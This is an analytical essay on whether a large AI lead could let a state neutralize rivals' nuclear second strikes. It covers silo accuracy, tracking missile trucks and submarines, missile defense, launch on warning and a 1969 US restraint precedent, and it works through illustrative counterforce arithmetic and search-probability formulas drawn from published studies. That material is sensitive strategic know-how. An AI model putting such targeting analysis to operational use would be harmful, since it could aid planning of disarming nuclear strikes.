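# Forgoing AI Capabilities That Would Neutralize Rivals' Nuclear Deterrents

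## What a secure second strike is and what could neutralize it

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate with nuclear weapons. The threat works only if a state could still carry it out after losing much of its arsenal, so deterrence depends on the *second strike*, which is nuclear retaliation by a state that has already been attacked. A second strike is *secure* if enough weapons would survive an attack and reach their targets to deter a rival from attacking. Nuclear powers spend heavily to keep their second strikes secure, and for decades none of them has been able to disarm a major rival without risking devastating retaliation.

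Several writers on AI think that a state with a large lead in AI could neutralize a rival's second strike by finding hidden missiles, tracking submarines or shooting down any missiles the rival still managed to launch. Rivals would have reason to fear such a lead long before anyone used it. To ease that fear, the leading state could try to forgo these capabilities. How much that would help depends on what a disarming attack requires and how far one capability can substitute for another.

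### Deterrence by retaliation

Two states are in *mutual vulnerability* when each can devastate the other even after being struck first. This is the condition behind the Cold War phrase "mutual assured destruction". Neither state can gain by striking first, and each has limited power to coerce the other. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official for technology and national security, discussed this in an interview that 80,000 Hours, a careers and research organization, published in March 2026. Winter-Levy observed that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet Washington has limited leverage over Moscow on anything the Russians care about enough to risk nuclear escalation.

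A second strike protects a state's own territory and government, but little beyond them. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, point out that the American arsenal did not keep Russia out of Ukraine, because the stakes for Americans were too low to make a nuclear threat believable. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, would outperform people at most economically valuable work.)

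Strategists disagree about how much retaliation is enough to deter an attack. According to Winter-Levy, the dominant view in academic writing is that destroying 90% of Russia's or China's weapons would still be a catastrophe for the attacker because of what the remaining 10% could do. American policy has long leaned toward *damage limitation*, which means reducing the harm a nuclear opponent could do, either through *counterforce* (attacks on its nuclear forces rather than its cities) or through missile defense. Supporters of that approach see a very large difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. Technical facts can't settle the disagreement, because the damage a government would find unacceptable depends on the stakes and on who is in charge, and nobody can fix the number in advance. *Neutralizing* a second strike therefore means reducing the retaliation a rival can expect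 to deliver to a level the attacker would accept, which may or may not be zero.

The odds of success matter as well as the damage. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic paper, gives the point at which a state would be indifferent between striking first and waiting:

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here V* is the smallest prize that would make the attack worthwhile, π the probability that it disarms the victim, D the damage to the attacker if it fails, and I a loss the attacker suffers either way. If I is zero, the prize must be worth as much as the damage when π = 0.5, a ninth as much when π = 0.9, and a ninety-ninth as much when π = 0.99. The model allows only complete success or complete failure, and no government is likely to choose nuclear war by this arithmetic. But it shows how a capability could weaken deterrence even if it were well short of certain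 to work.

### Silos, trucks, submarines and bombers

The largest nuclear powers spread their weapons over several kinds of launcher so that no single method of attack can reach them all. The full set, a "triad", consists of missiles on land, missiles at sea, and bombers.

Some land-based missiles stand in silos, which are hardened underground launch tubes. Attackers know where the silos are but need almost a direct hit to destroy one. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) notes that silo missiles also react faster than any other part of the arsenal. Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks, which survive by hiding and moving. Nuclear-powered ballistic missile submarines (SSBNs) carry nuclear missiles at sea, and most analysts consider them the hardest part of the triad to destroy. A single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, and Britain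 relies on submarines alone. Bombers are vulnerable on the ground, but they can take off at short notice and, unlike missiles, be called back.

These protections are weaker in peacetime. Pimpale's essay *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* notes that Russia and China normally keep their missile trucks in garrisons, and that most nuclear states have only a fraction of their submarines on patrol. In a crisis, states disperse these forces, which makes them harder to destroy.

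A state can also save its silo missiles by firing them before the attacker's warheads land, which is called *launch on warning*. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. In that time, satellites must detect the heat of the launch, radars must confirm it, leaders must decide whether to fire, and their order must reach the crews. American doctrine permits launch on warning but does not commit the country to it. A 1981 directive aimed to leave Soviet planners with "strong uncertainty as to how we might actually respond", while in 1997 a National Security Council official described the policy as waiting for actual detonations. Russia announced in 2024 that reliable information about a massive launch could be grounds for nuclear use, and a Chinese military document allows for retaliation before the enemy's warheads arrive. Pimpale,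 who collects these statements, suspects that all three countries would probably wait for at least one explosion.

They have good reason to hesitate, because warning systems fail. In 1980 Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, was a minute from telephoning the president about hundreds of incoming missiles when another call told him it was a false alarm. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system indicated an American attack, and the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a malfunction. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, calls this the most prominent public case of a machine error nearly causing nuclear war.

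### Attacks on command and control

Winter-Levy and Lalwani identify three ways to neutralize a second strike. The attacker can destroy the weapons before launch (strategists call this a "splendid" first strike if it destroys them all), cut the links between leaders and launchers, or intercept the weapons after launch. AI might help the attacker find missile trucks and submarines in large amounts of sensor data, and tell real warheads from decoys in flight. Using AI against command links raises different problems.

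A nuclear command system gathers warning, supports the leaders' decision and carries their order to the forces. The American one comprises more than 150 separate systems, from infrared satellites to mobile command centers. AI offers little help against the sturdiest parts. Some bunkers lie 700 meters underground, and the difficulty is destroying them rather than finding them. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible route and also the hardest to assess. The attacker would face some of the world's best-protected networks and would probably need lasting access to them, and the discovery of an intruder could itself set off an escalation. The attacker also could not rehearse against the real target. Goldstein and Salib add that the weapons themselves are not connected to any network, although the systems that transmit launch orders might be open to attack. Even Pimpale, who takes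 the danger to deterrence more seriously than they do, thinks it unlikely that anyone could hack launch-on-warning systems outright, and expects confusion and delay instead.

An attack on a country's leadership could delay retaliation but would not necessarily prevent it. British submarine commanders carry a "letter of last resort", which they open if they conclude that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country, and which may instruct them to fire. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, for the same situation. Winter-Levy describes it as an automatic trigger, while Pimpale says it passed launch authority to a bunker whose crew would then decide. Horowitz reports disagreement over whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay that otherwise rates the military potential of AI very high, estimates that an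 attack on the leadership would give the attacker a few minutes or hours to hunt for the surviving weapons. That time would be of little use to an attacker without the means to find them.

Fear of such an attack may be dangerous even if the attack never comes. A government that doubts its orders would get through can give launch authority to officers in the field, rely more on launch on warning, or build a dead hand of its own, all of which raise the risk of a launch its leaders did not intend. *Introduction*, the opening essay of the *Texas National Security Review* roundtable to which Horowitz contributed, warns that many satellites and communications networks serve both conventional and nuclear forces, so a victim could mistake an attack on its conventional forces for the start of a disarming strike. Horowitz argues that the more confidence a state has in its second strike, the less likely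 it is to bring AI into its nuclear forces in dangerous ways.

### Counting the warheads that arrive

A simple sum brings the pieces together. For each type of force, multiply the number of warheads by their chance of surviving the first strike. Add up the results, then multiply the total by the share that gets past the attacker's defenses:

expected arriving warheads = (N₁s₁ + N₂s₂ + N₃s₃ + …) × p

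N is the number of warheads of each type, s is their chance of surviving, and p is the share that penetrates. The figures in the following example are invented and don't describe any real country.

| Force | Warheads | Chance of surviving | Survivors | Survivors if the attacker can track submarines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silos | 300 | 5% | 15 | 15 |
| Mobile launchers | 60 | 30% | 18 | 18 |
| Submarines at sea | 40 | 100%, or 10% with tracking | 40 | 4 |
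| Total | 400 | | 73 | 37 |

With no missile defense, 73 warheads arrive, or 37 if the attacker can track submarines. A defense that stops 80% of them lets through about 15, or about 7 with submarine tracking. One that stops 95% lets through about 4, or about 2 with tracking.

Warheads that survive on land are added to those that survive at sea, so destroying more on land does not reduce the 40 that are safe at sea. Missile defense reduces both, because it multiplies everything inside the bracket by the share of warheads it fails to stop. Tracking halves the number of survivors and the 80% defense stops four-fifths of the rest, which leaves a tenth of the original 73. Pimpale likewise says that the stronger the missile defense, the less thorough the first strike has to be.

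Forgoing a single capability can therefore protect the rival. If the attacker in the example can track submarines but gives up missile defense, 37 warheads arrive. If it keeps the 80% defense but gives up tracking, about 15 do. Few governments would accept either outcome. The protection fails if a remaining capability is nearly perfect on its own. With a 95% defense, giving up submarine tracking raises the number of warheads that arrive only from 2 to 4. Similarly, an attacker that could destroy every warhead before launch would not need a defense.

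This calculation leaves out several things. It gives averages, but the warheads on a submarine survive or are lost together. If all 40 warheads at sea were on one submarine with a 10% chance of survival, the average would be four surviving warheads, but the actual number would be either none or 40. An attacker expecting about 7 warheads to get through its 80% defense would therefore run a one-in-ten risk of about 15. The survival figures also assume that the victim waits until after the attack to launch. If it launched every silo missile on warning, 358 warheads would leave instead of 73, and about 18 would get through even the 95% defense. Finally, the share of warheads the defense stops is not constant, since a large salvo can exhaust the interceptors. Destroying more weapons on the ground therefore tends to improve the defense too, and the combined effect may be greater than simply multiplying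 the two rates suggests.

### Whether a large AI lead could overturn deterrence

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) distinguish two advantages a leader in AI might gain. "Subnuclear dominance" would let it overpower adversaries, for example with cyberweapons or drones, while their nuclear deterrents stayed intact. A "strategic monopoly" would overturn the nuclear balance and leave rivals at the leader's mercy. They name several possible routes to the monopoly, including a "transparent ocean" in which submarines can no longer hide and an anti-missile system that removes rivals' ability to strike back. They don't estimate how likely these routes are, and they concede that the American missile defense program of the 1980s never came near an impermeable shield.

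What they fear is more commonly called *decisive strategic advantage*, the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all forms of power and to keep that position indefinitely. Pimpale uses the term more narrowly, for a state that could disable every other nuclear arsenal at once without suffering unacceptable damage. The difference matters because disarming a rival does not by itself make it obey. Winter-Levy objects that the phrase conflates several different things. The United States had nuclear weapons before the Soviet Union did but never launched a nuclear strike to keep its lead, and it later lost to opponents with far weaker technology in Vietnam and Afghanistan. Still, a rival may act before the concept is clear. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises the possibility that the mere impression of such capabilities would undermine deterrence.

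Pimpale argues that the tools of a disarming strike have always been physically possible but prohibitively expensive. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, the defender has to spend ten times as much as the attacker. He expects AI-assisted research to cut the cost of military hardware by an order of magnitude by the mid-2030s, and so to reverse the ratio for whichever country leads. In his example the interceptor then costs $100,000, but that is a hundredfold drop. A tenfold drop would only bring the interceptor down to the price of the missile, and the leader would still have to outspend its rival to win. In a longer essay, Pimpale refers to savings of "orders of magnitude". His argument needs savings that large, but they are much harder to establish.

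Winter-Levy and Lalwani think deterrence will probably survive, mainly because a successful attack would be so hard. The attacker must find and destroy all of its rival's nuclear forces at nearly the same time, using a plan it can never test, while the rival can respond with netting, decoys and faster trucks. They make one large exception, for a case in which AI progress turns into military advantage faster than other states can adapt, leaving those states vulnerable for a time. Those states might not notice, since better analysis of intelligence that the leading state already collects leaves no visible trace.

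Edward Geist, a scholar at RAND, doubts that AI will favor the side searching for the other's weapons. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, he thinks AI may improve deception more than awareness, and that such a "fog of war machine" would help deterrence hold. Hendrycks and colleagues list the same machine among the superweapons that might destabilize the balance. Both views can be right because the effect depends on who has the machine. A defender can use it to hide its missiles, and an attacker can use it to hide its preparations.

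Much of this dispute depends on relative speed. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) expresses hope that constant innovation could likely always preserve an American ability to respond, but also raises the concern that strategic systems take so long to modify that an adversary with powerful AI might stay ahead. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* treats nuclear weapons as a way to buy time, which China could probably use because it has its own AI industry. Russia has almost none and would eventually fall behind, and the smaller nuclear powers would be even easier to disarm. Comparing how well states could use that time seems the most useful approach, though the evidence on every side is qualitative and much of the information needed for a proper calculation is classified.

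Goldstein and Salib argue that what a state would gain by winning the AI race depends on whether nuclear deterrence holds. If it does, the winner could expect to prevail in proxy wars and get its way in places like the South China Sea, but it could not safely invade a rival whose arsenal remained intact. Without deterrence, the first nuclear state to develop AGI might quickly become the only effective nuclear power, able to demand tribute or annex territory. They expect other nuclear states to foresee this and take very dangerous steps to preserve their deterrents, even hiding a stockpile that a cornered government would detonate on its own soil in the hope of causing a nuclear winter.

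## Finding and destroying missiles on land

Silos are in known locations, so a missile in one survives an attack only if the concrete and steel around it withstand the explosion. A blast that a silo would survive would destroy a missile truck, so trucks depend on staying hidden. An attacker therefore needs accurate weapons to destroy silos and timely information to find trucks. Accuracy had already improved greatly before modern AI, so AI could make more difference to the search for trucks.

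### Silos and the accuracy of warheads

Engineers express a missile's accuracy as its circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle around the target within which half the warheads would land. A common approximation gives the chance that one warhead destroys a silo:

p = 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²)

R is the greatest distance at which the explosion would still destroy the silo. It grows only with the cube root of explosive power, so doubling R requires a warhead eight times as powerful. Halving the CEP raises p as much as doubling R does, without a more powerful warhead.

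The American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that better accuracy has largely ended the protection silos gave missiles. Their policy brief, the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, estimates that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance by 2017. They credit better guidance and better knowledge of the submarine's position at launch. By the formula above, that increase requires the CEP to fall to about a fifth of its old value if the warhead stays the same, or explosive power to rise about 120-fold if accuracy stays the same.

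Suppose the attacker aims one warhead at each of 200 silos. If each warhead has a 9% chance of destroying its silo, 182 silos survive on average. If the chance is 90%, 20 survive. With two warheads per silo, the averages fall to 166 at 9% and 2 at 90%. This arithmetic assumes that each warhead succeeds or fails independently, and that the missiles are still in their silos when the warheads arrive.

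Accurate submarine-launched missiles also make it harder for the defender to launch on warning. Pimpale notes that a submarine close to the coast can fire on a low trajectory and reach inland targets in under 10 minutes, while he thinks leaders need at least 15 minutes to assess an attack and order a reply. Greater accuracy also lets the attacker use smaller warheads. Pimpale estimates that this could cut civilian deaths from millions to tens of thousands, which might weaken one of the strongest political restraints on such an attack.

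None of this depends on a lead in AI. In an earlier article, *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons*, Lieber and Press say the technology behind accurate missiles is widely available and within reach of Russia, China and Pakistan. A leading state already has missiles accurate enough to destroy silos, so promising not to develop that accuracy would not remove the capability.

### Simulated disarming strikes

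Lieber and Press first made their case in "The End of MAD?" (2006), which challenged entrenched beliefs about nuclear deterrence (Ludvik 2017, *Article Review 88*). They simulated an American surprise attack using public data on Russian forces and standard estimates of accuracy, reliability and blast. In the simulation, the attack had a good chance of destroying all of Russia's long-range nuclear forces. But the simulation assumed that Russia was at peacetime alert and had no chance to launch on warning. Pimpale accepts much of their reasoning but considers several of their assumptions optimistic.

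In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), Lieber and Press extended their earlier argument about accuracy to remote sensing and concluded that hiding missiles had also become less reliable. They recommended that the United States improve its counterforce capabilities and avoid cutting its arsenal.

The Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang simulated attacks on China's nuclear forces by the Soviet Union in 1984 and by the United States in 2000 and 2010. His paper *Living with Uncertainty* (2020) found that Chinese retaliation had been, and remained, "far from assured". Wu is no more optimistic about survivability than Lieber and Press, but he disagrees with them about what deterrence requires. His earlier article, *Certainty of Uncertainty*, explained that China relies on "first strike uncertainty", which means keeping an attacker from being confident of complete success. China went decades with a force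 that a first strike might have destroyed, and no one attacked it. That is consistent with Wu's theory, though the other powers may have had no reason to attack.

In the summary of a talk, Wu (2019) also judged it "highly unlikely", given China's economic and technical capacity, that the United States could reduce China's deterrent below its 2010 level. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) later published *Is the Hunt Back On?*, which applied Wu's model to China's current forces and to a notional force for 2035. It found that the number of weapons left for retaliation "remains quite small" despite China's rapid buildup. If that is right, even a modest improvement in American counterforce could matter a good deal to China, and so could a believable promise to forgo it.

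### Following a missile truck

In the 1991 Gulf War, an American-led coalition carried out roughly 1,500 air strikes in 43 days against Iraq's mobile Scud missile launchers. Aircrews reported destroying about 80 launchers, and special forces claimed about 20 more. The official survey of the air war could not confirm that airplanes had destroyed any. Most of the objects they hit seem to have been decoys, tanker trucks and other vehicles with similar heat and radar signatures. *Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle?* (Loss 2019) describes this campaign and the preparations for the 2003 invasion, when 15 intelligence agencies and commands mapped the roads and hiding places that Scud crews might use. No Scuds appeared, so the new methods were never tested against them.

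To destroy a nuclear missile truck, an attacker has to get an image of it, recognize it, track it and hit it before it moves away, and the truck survives if any of these steps fails.

Getting the image depends on how often a satellite passes overhead. The most useful satellites carry synthetic aperture radar, which works at night and through cloud. It builds an image from echoes collected as the satellite moves. Lieber and Press estimate that 20 such satellites could cover at least 90% of North Korea's roads on as many as 50 passes a day. That averages one pass every 29 minutes, and a missile crew that knows the timetable can stay under cover during each pass and drive in between. By simple proportion, a pass every minute would take almost 600 satellites. SpaceX's Starlink network already has thousands of satellites in orbit, although they carry communications equipment rather than imaging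 radar.

Lieber and Press filled the gaps with drones. Four drones flying outside North Korea's borders and four inside its airspace would keep about 97% of the roads under continuous watch. This part of their result doesn't transfer well to larger powers. Pimpale expects Russian and Chinese air defenses to shoot down most of the drones, and the attacker would need dozens. Sending them in before the attack could also alert the victim.

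The coverage figures don't account for the difficulty of recognizing launchers. Loss points out that Lieber and Press assumed that any launcher in view would be identified as a target. Machine-learning programs learn from examples, and there are few pictures of real launchers and many of other trucks. If one truck in 10,000 is a launcher, a program that never reports a launcher is right 99.99% of the time but useless. If a program that does report launchers scans 500,000 trucks, 50 of which are launchers, and wrongly flags one ordinary truck in a thousand, it produces about 500 false alarms, ten for every real launcher. Training it on artificial pictures of launchers may produce even more false alarms, because it may learn to flag anything that resembles them.

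Pimpale is more confident about recognition. Commercial radar satellites can already image moving objects the size of a truck, and an older American radar plane, the E-8 JSTARS, could tell tanks from trucks. But telling a launcher from a decoy built to look like one is much harder than telling a tank from a truck.

The attacker must then follow the truck. At 60 kilometers an hour, it can travel 29 kilometers between passes that are 29 minutes apart, and every junction adds to the places it might be. Continuous coverage solves this only until something interrupts it. Imaging radar views the ground at an angle, so mountains leave shadows in its images, and Russia and China deliberately route many patrols through mountains. If a truck disappears into a valley or tunnel and several similar trucks come out, the attacker has to start again.

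The last obstacle is the delay before the strike. Even if the attacker launches a missile immediately and it arrives in 10 minutes, a moving truck can be 10 kilometers from where the attacker last saw it. The attacker must update the missile's aim in flight, cover the area with several warheads, or wait for the truck to stop.

Small weaknesses in these steps add up. If each of the four works 90% of the time, the attacker destroys 66% of the trucks. If each works 99% of the time, it destroys 96% of them, but its chance of destroying all 50 trucks in a fleet is only about 13%, assuming failures are independent. In practice, one trick might save many trucks at once. An attacker with good missile defenses could accept a few survivors. It could also strike in peacetime, when most of the trucks are in their garrisons and the search is unnecessary.

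### Where AI helps

AI helps most with recognition and sensor fusion, which combines data from different sensors into one picture. Human analysts cannot keep up with the images that modern sensors collect, and the Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 to sort drone video by machine. A forum post, *AI and ISR*, compares the search before AI to looking through every book ever printed for one figure, which has moved by the time someone finds it.

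Loss nevertheless expected AI to improve counterforce only marginally. Some of his technical objections have probably weakened since 2019, because newer vision systems can learn to recognize an object from far fewer examples. His objection about testing has held up better. An attacker can practice finding trucks during its rival's exercises, but it can't learn how the system would perform against crews who are really trying to hide without starting the war. The rival may also have corrupted the images the system learned from.

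AI can't move a satellite faster along its orbit, let a sensor see through a mountain or take much time off a missile's flight. Better software may speed up the decision to fire, but attacking a nuclear power would still require a political decision. Pimpale himself says AI is not what limits the basic capability. He believes a satellite constellation able to track trucks continuously across a whole country could be built today. The United States plans to launch the first satellites of such a system in 2028. Pimpale expects AI to contribute somewhat faster manufacturing, better image fusion, and new sensors such as a laser that detects a truck's exhaust from orbit.

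Pimpale expects larger savings for the satellites, missiles and interceptors that a disarming strike would need. His evidence includes the financial accounts of two space companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28% to 48% of their spending, administration and sales 21% to 22%, and production 31% to 51%. Even if AI eliminated the first two costs, total costs would fall only two- or threefold. To reach the tenfold drop he forecasts, production costs would also have to fall by roughly 70% to 80%. He thinks they could fall a long way. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to find its orientation, can cost more than $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Much of the difference pays for testing and engineering spread over a small number of units. This makes large savings plausible for some components, but it doesn't show that they are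 achievable for a whole constellation.

Pimpale's assumptions about AI progress already look too slow. He assumes that AI systems in 2026 can complete one-hour tasks with 80% reliability and expects them to handle multi-day tasks in the early 2030s. METR, a research organization, measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more for tasks the model completes half the time. That is already at least two working days, although at 50% reliability rather than 80%. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), estimated that the length of tasks AI systems can complete with 80% reliability, as METR measures it, doubles every 4.2 months.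 At that rate, systems would progress from one-hour tasks to 16-hour tasks in about 17 months, years before Pimpale expects.

METR's tasks mostly involve software, so we can't infer much from its results about the mid-2030s date for military hardware or how fast a factory could build radar satellites. Pimpale expects new satellites to take at least a year or two even with very capable AI. If the software is ready early, testing, manufacturing and launches will account for more of the delay.

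### How a defender can respond

Some of the defender's best countermeasures are cheap, such as covering roads with metal mesh, which blocks radar much as the mesh in a microwave oven's door keeps radiation in. Pimpale thinks a defender could cover patrol routes within months, which is faster than an attacker could launch a new satellite constellation. But an attacker that built its system secretly might find the missile trucks before the mesh went up. The attacker therefore has a reason for secrecy, and the defender has a reason to install the mesh before it has proof of a threat.

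The attacker can counter these covers. Cameras looking straight down can see through mesh, so the defender must add opaque cloth. A laser might detect exhaust leaking through the cloth, so the defender must seal and ventilate the tunnel or switch to electric trucks. The covers would also block phone and navigation signals, making them a nuisance on public roads. Pimpale therefore expects a few hundred miles of tunnel on remote government land. Confining the trucks to these tunnels removes much of their advantage. If one warhead could wreck the trucks along five kilometers of tunnel, 100 warheads would cover 500 kilometers (about 310 miles) without the attacker having to find a single truck. The United States considered similarly elaborate shelters for its MX missile in the 1980s and abandoned them.

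A defender can instead keep more trucks on the road in peacetime. This takes them out of the garrison, where they are easy targets, but it exposes nuclear weapons to accidents and puts more strain on crews and command links. Decoys also burden both sides. If each real launcher travels with nine convincing imitations, the attacker needs ten times as many weapons, and the defender needs vehicles and crews for all ten.

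AI could make deception easier. Geist, whose "fog of war machine" came up earlier, set out the idea in RAND's *Military Deception* (2019), first published by War on the Rocks. AI would plan the deception as a whole, choosing which false signals to send and which real ones to hide. Geist writes that software for spotting fakes might not help the attacker much, because it has to learn from genuine examples and the defender can limit the attacker's chances to collect them. The defender can also add the telltale flaws of a fake to its real signals, so that the attacker learns to ignore them.

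Geist also co-wrote a broader RAND assessment published in January (Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues 2026), which treats hiding versus finding as one of four basic contests in warfare. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable*, the assessment concludes that AI may thicken the fog of war. Swarms of decoys, fake radio traffic and movements timed for gaps in satellite coverage could leave the searching side with more possibilities than it could sort out. The researchers add that sensor fusion is "NP-hard", meaning no known method solves every case quickly as the amount of data grows.

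That mathematical point is weaker than it sounds, because an attacker doesn't need a perfect solution to every possible case, and computers often find good answers to NP-hard problems. The researchers' other argument, that even a superintelligent system cannot analyze information it doesn't have, is stronger. The RAND work concerns warfare in general, and hiding should work better in nuclear deterrence than in most battles. A nuclear power that hides only a tenth of its missiles may still deter an attack, whereas an army that hides the same share of its tanks has probably lost.

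The defender can also build more missiles. In 2021, satellite images revealed three large new silo fields in Gansu, Xinjiang and Inner Mongolia. Wieninger (2025), in *China's Nuclear Rise*, says each could hold scores of intercontinental missiles. More silos force the attacker to use more warheads even when it knows where every silo is, and the defender can leave some silos empty. Pimpale thinks this works in the short term, but that the defender could not keep up if AI let the attacker build weapons more cheaply than the defender could dig silos.

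Uncertainty about American aims adds to the incentive. Glaser and Fetter (2016) quote Chinese experts who thought something was seriously wrong in the relationship because Washington would not say whether it accepted mutual vulnerability. Lieber and Press see a related problem for arms control, since every missile a weaker state gives up leaves its stronger rival with fewer targets, while the rival's sensors and conventional weapons keep improving. A leading state that wanted a rival to limit its arsenal would therefore probably have to offer some restraint on counterforce in return.

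### The accuracy assurance of 1969

Lieber and Press doubt that such restraint would achieve much. They expect the United States to keep improving the sensors and precision weapons that counterforce relies on, whatever it decides about nuclear strategy, because armies also need them for conventional war. The United States did once disclaim a narrower capability, enough accuracy for multiple-warhead missiles to destroy silos.

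In 1969 the United States was preparing to deploy missiles that each carried several warheads aimed at separate targets. Edward Brooke, a Republican senator from Massachusetts, feared that accurate versions would threaten Soviet silos and push both countries toward striking first. The Nixon administration assured him that it had no program to develop multiple warheads that could destroy silos. The assurance described current plans without limiting future ones, and the Soviet Union made no promise in return.

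The assurance required the administration to give up little. The Minuteman III missile entered service in 1970 with three warheads, and the main public argument for them was that they could get past Soviet missile defenses, which did not require the accuracy to destroy silos.

Congress could partly check the assurance, because it would have to fund any new warhead or guidance system. The Soviet Union was much less able to check it, because its satellites could count American silos but could not show how close an American warhead would land to its target. Guidance also improves in small steps and for many reasons, so even a well-informed senator might have struggled to say which improvement went too far.

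The policy changed under James Schlesinger, who became secretary of defense in 1973. In January 1974 he announced that the United States would plan for more limited nuclear strikes, including strikes on military targets, and Nixon signed the new policy that month as National Security Decision Memorandum 242. Schlesinger also asked Congress to fund better guidance and a more powerful warhead for Minuteman III. Supporters of greater accuracy could now present it as restraint, since a precise attack on a few military targets would kill fewer people than an attack on cities.

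The Soviet Union had meanwhile begun testing multiple warheads on missiles larger than the American ones, and the arms agreements of 1972 did not limit such warheads. Schlesinger argued that the United States should not let the Soviet Union be the only side able to destroy silos. The United States broke no treaty and lost no Soviet concession by dropping the assurance. The improved Minuteman warheads began entering service in 1979. By 1983, according to Pimpale, a secret government study had found that under generous assumptions the new MX missile might allow the United States to destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos.

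## Tracking missile submarines

Missile submarines are harder to track than missile trucks, which need roads and are visible to satellites whenever they leave cover. A submarine can move in any direction, and seawater blocks radar almost at the surface and light within a few hundred meters. To destroy missile submarines before they fire, an attacker must find every one at sea and still know where each is when the attacker's weapons arrive. The United States probably came close to doing this against the Soviet Union for part of the Cold War, and analysts disagree about whether AI could let a leading state do it.

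### Why submarines are hard to find

Sound carries much farther than light or radio waves in seawater, so navies hunt submarines mainly by listening. *Passive sonar* uses underwater microphones, called hydrophones, to pick up the noise of a submarine's machinery and propeller. Builders respond by isolating the machinery from the hull and making propellers quieter. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) notes that nuclear submarines are now so hard to hear that they occasionally collide with each other. A British and a French submarine did so in the Atlantic in 2009.

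The sea itself is noisy. In the deep South China Sea, background noise can vary a hundredfold between winter and summer. In the Barents Sea, north of Russia, growing ship traffic has recently raised the noise by about 10 decibels a decade, a tenfold increase in intensity.

Chinese naval researchers estimated how far away American and Japanese hydrophones could detect a submarine in the Miyako Strait, a 250-kilometer-wide exit from the East China Sea. A large array on the seabed might detect a fast submarine at 50 to 90 kilometers, but a slow one at only 5 to 63 kilometers. An array towed behind a ship might detect a slow submarine at only 1 to 6 kilometers. Missile submarines don't need to travel fast, so the ranges for slow submarines matter most.

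A searcher that can hear a slow submarine up to 5 kilometers away on either side and travels at 20 kilometers an hour sweeps 200 square kilometers an hour. American missile submarines can use tens of millions of square kilometers of ocean, and one searcher would need about 17 years to sweep 30 million square kilometers once. A hundred searchers would need two months, during which a submarine could move into water they had already covered. Stefanick explains that, for this reason, a random search takes about three times as long as one complete sweep to reach a 95% chance of finding a moving submarine, and more than four times as long to reach 99%.

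Russia and China can't rely on distance in the same way, because their submarines have been easier to hear and their routes to the open ocean pass close to American allies. They therefore keep most patrols in *bastions*, nearby seas that their own ships, aircraft and sensors can defend. Russia probably uses the Barents and Kara Seas in the Arctic and the Sea of Okhotsk in the Pacific, while China is likely to use the South China Sea and the Yellow Sea. An adversary hunting submarines in a bastion has far less water to search but is in much more danger while searching.

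### Keeping track of a submarine

A single detection soon loses its value. If a submarine can travel at speed v, then t hours after the last contact it may be anywhere in a circle with an area of πv²t². Doubling the time makes the circle four times as large. If a searcher that sweeps S square kilometers an hour starts looking after t hours and never gives up, its chance of ever finding the submarine is roughly

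P = 1 − e^(−S / (πv²t))

The chance stays below 100% even in an endless search because the circle keeps growing faster than the searcher can cover it. The table uses the searcher from the example above and a submarine moving at 10 kilometers an hour. The last column uses Pimpale's estimate that a one-megaton nuclear depth charge can destroy a submarine within 2.25 miles (3.6 kilometers), and ignores the overlap between explosions.

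| Time since last contact | Radius of circle | Area to search | Chance that one searcher ever finds it | Depth charges needed to cover the circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1.7 km | 9 km² | 98% | 1 |
| 1 hour | 10 km | 314 km² | 47% | 8 |
| 6 hours | 60 km | 11,300 km² | 10% | 275 |
| 24 hours | 240 km | 181,000 km² | 3% | 4,400 |

Coastlines and the edges of a bastion would limit the circle's growth, and more searchers would improve the odds of detection. But an attacker with a day-old position knows little more than that the submarine is somewhere in a large sea.

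The traditional way to keep contact is to trail the missile submarine with an *attack submarine*, which hunts ships and other submarines. If the attack submarine picks up its target outside the target's home port, it doesn't have to search for it. But trailing is hard to keep up because passive sonar gives the direction of a sound without a reliable distance. The follower has to maneuver to work out the distance, so it needs to be faster than its target while staying quiet enough to avoid notice. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain the advantage over Russia and China that it had over the Soviet navy.

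A missile submarine can also expose its pursuer by leading it past friendly sensors, a practice that Cold War analysts called "delousing". Before a trail begins, the two sides are searching for each other. If the defender's sensors are three times as likely in any given hour to find the attack submarine as the attack submarine is to find the missile submarine, the defender will detect its opponent first 75% of the time.

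### Other ways to detect a submarine

*Active sonar* sends out a pulse of sound and listens for the echo, so it can find even a silent submarine. Pimpale puts the range of the most powerful low-frequency systems at roughly 50 to 100 kilometers. The submarine can usually hear the pulse from much farther away than the searcher can hear the echo, which gives the submarine time to leave. Being heard matters less to a defender patrolling its own bastion, since it has no need to hide.

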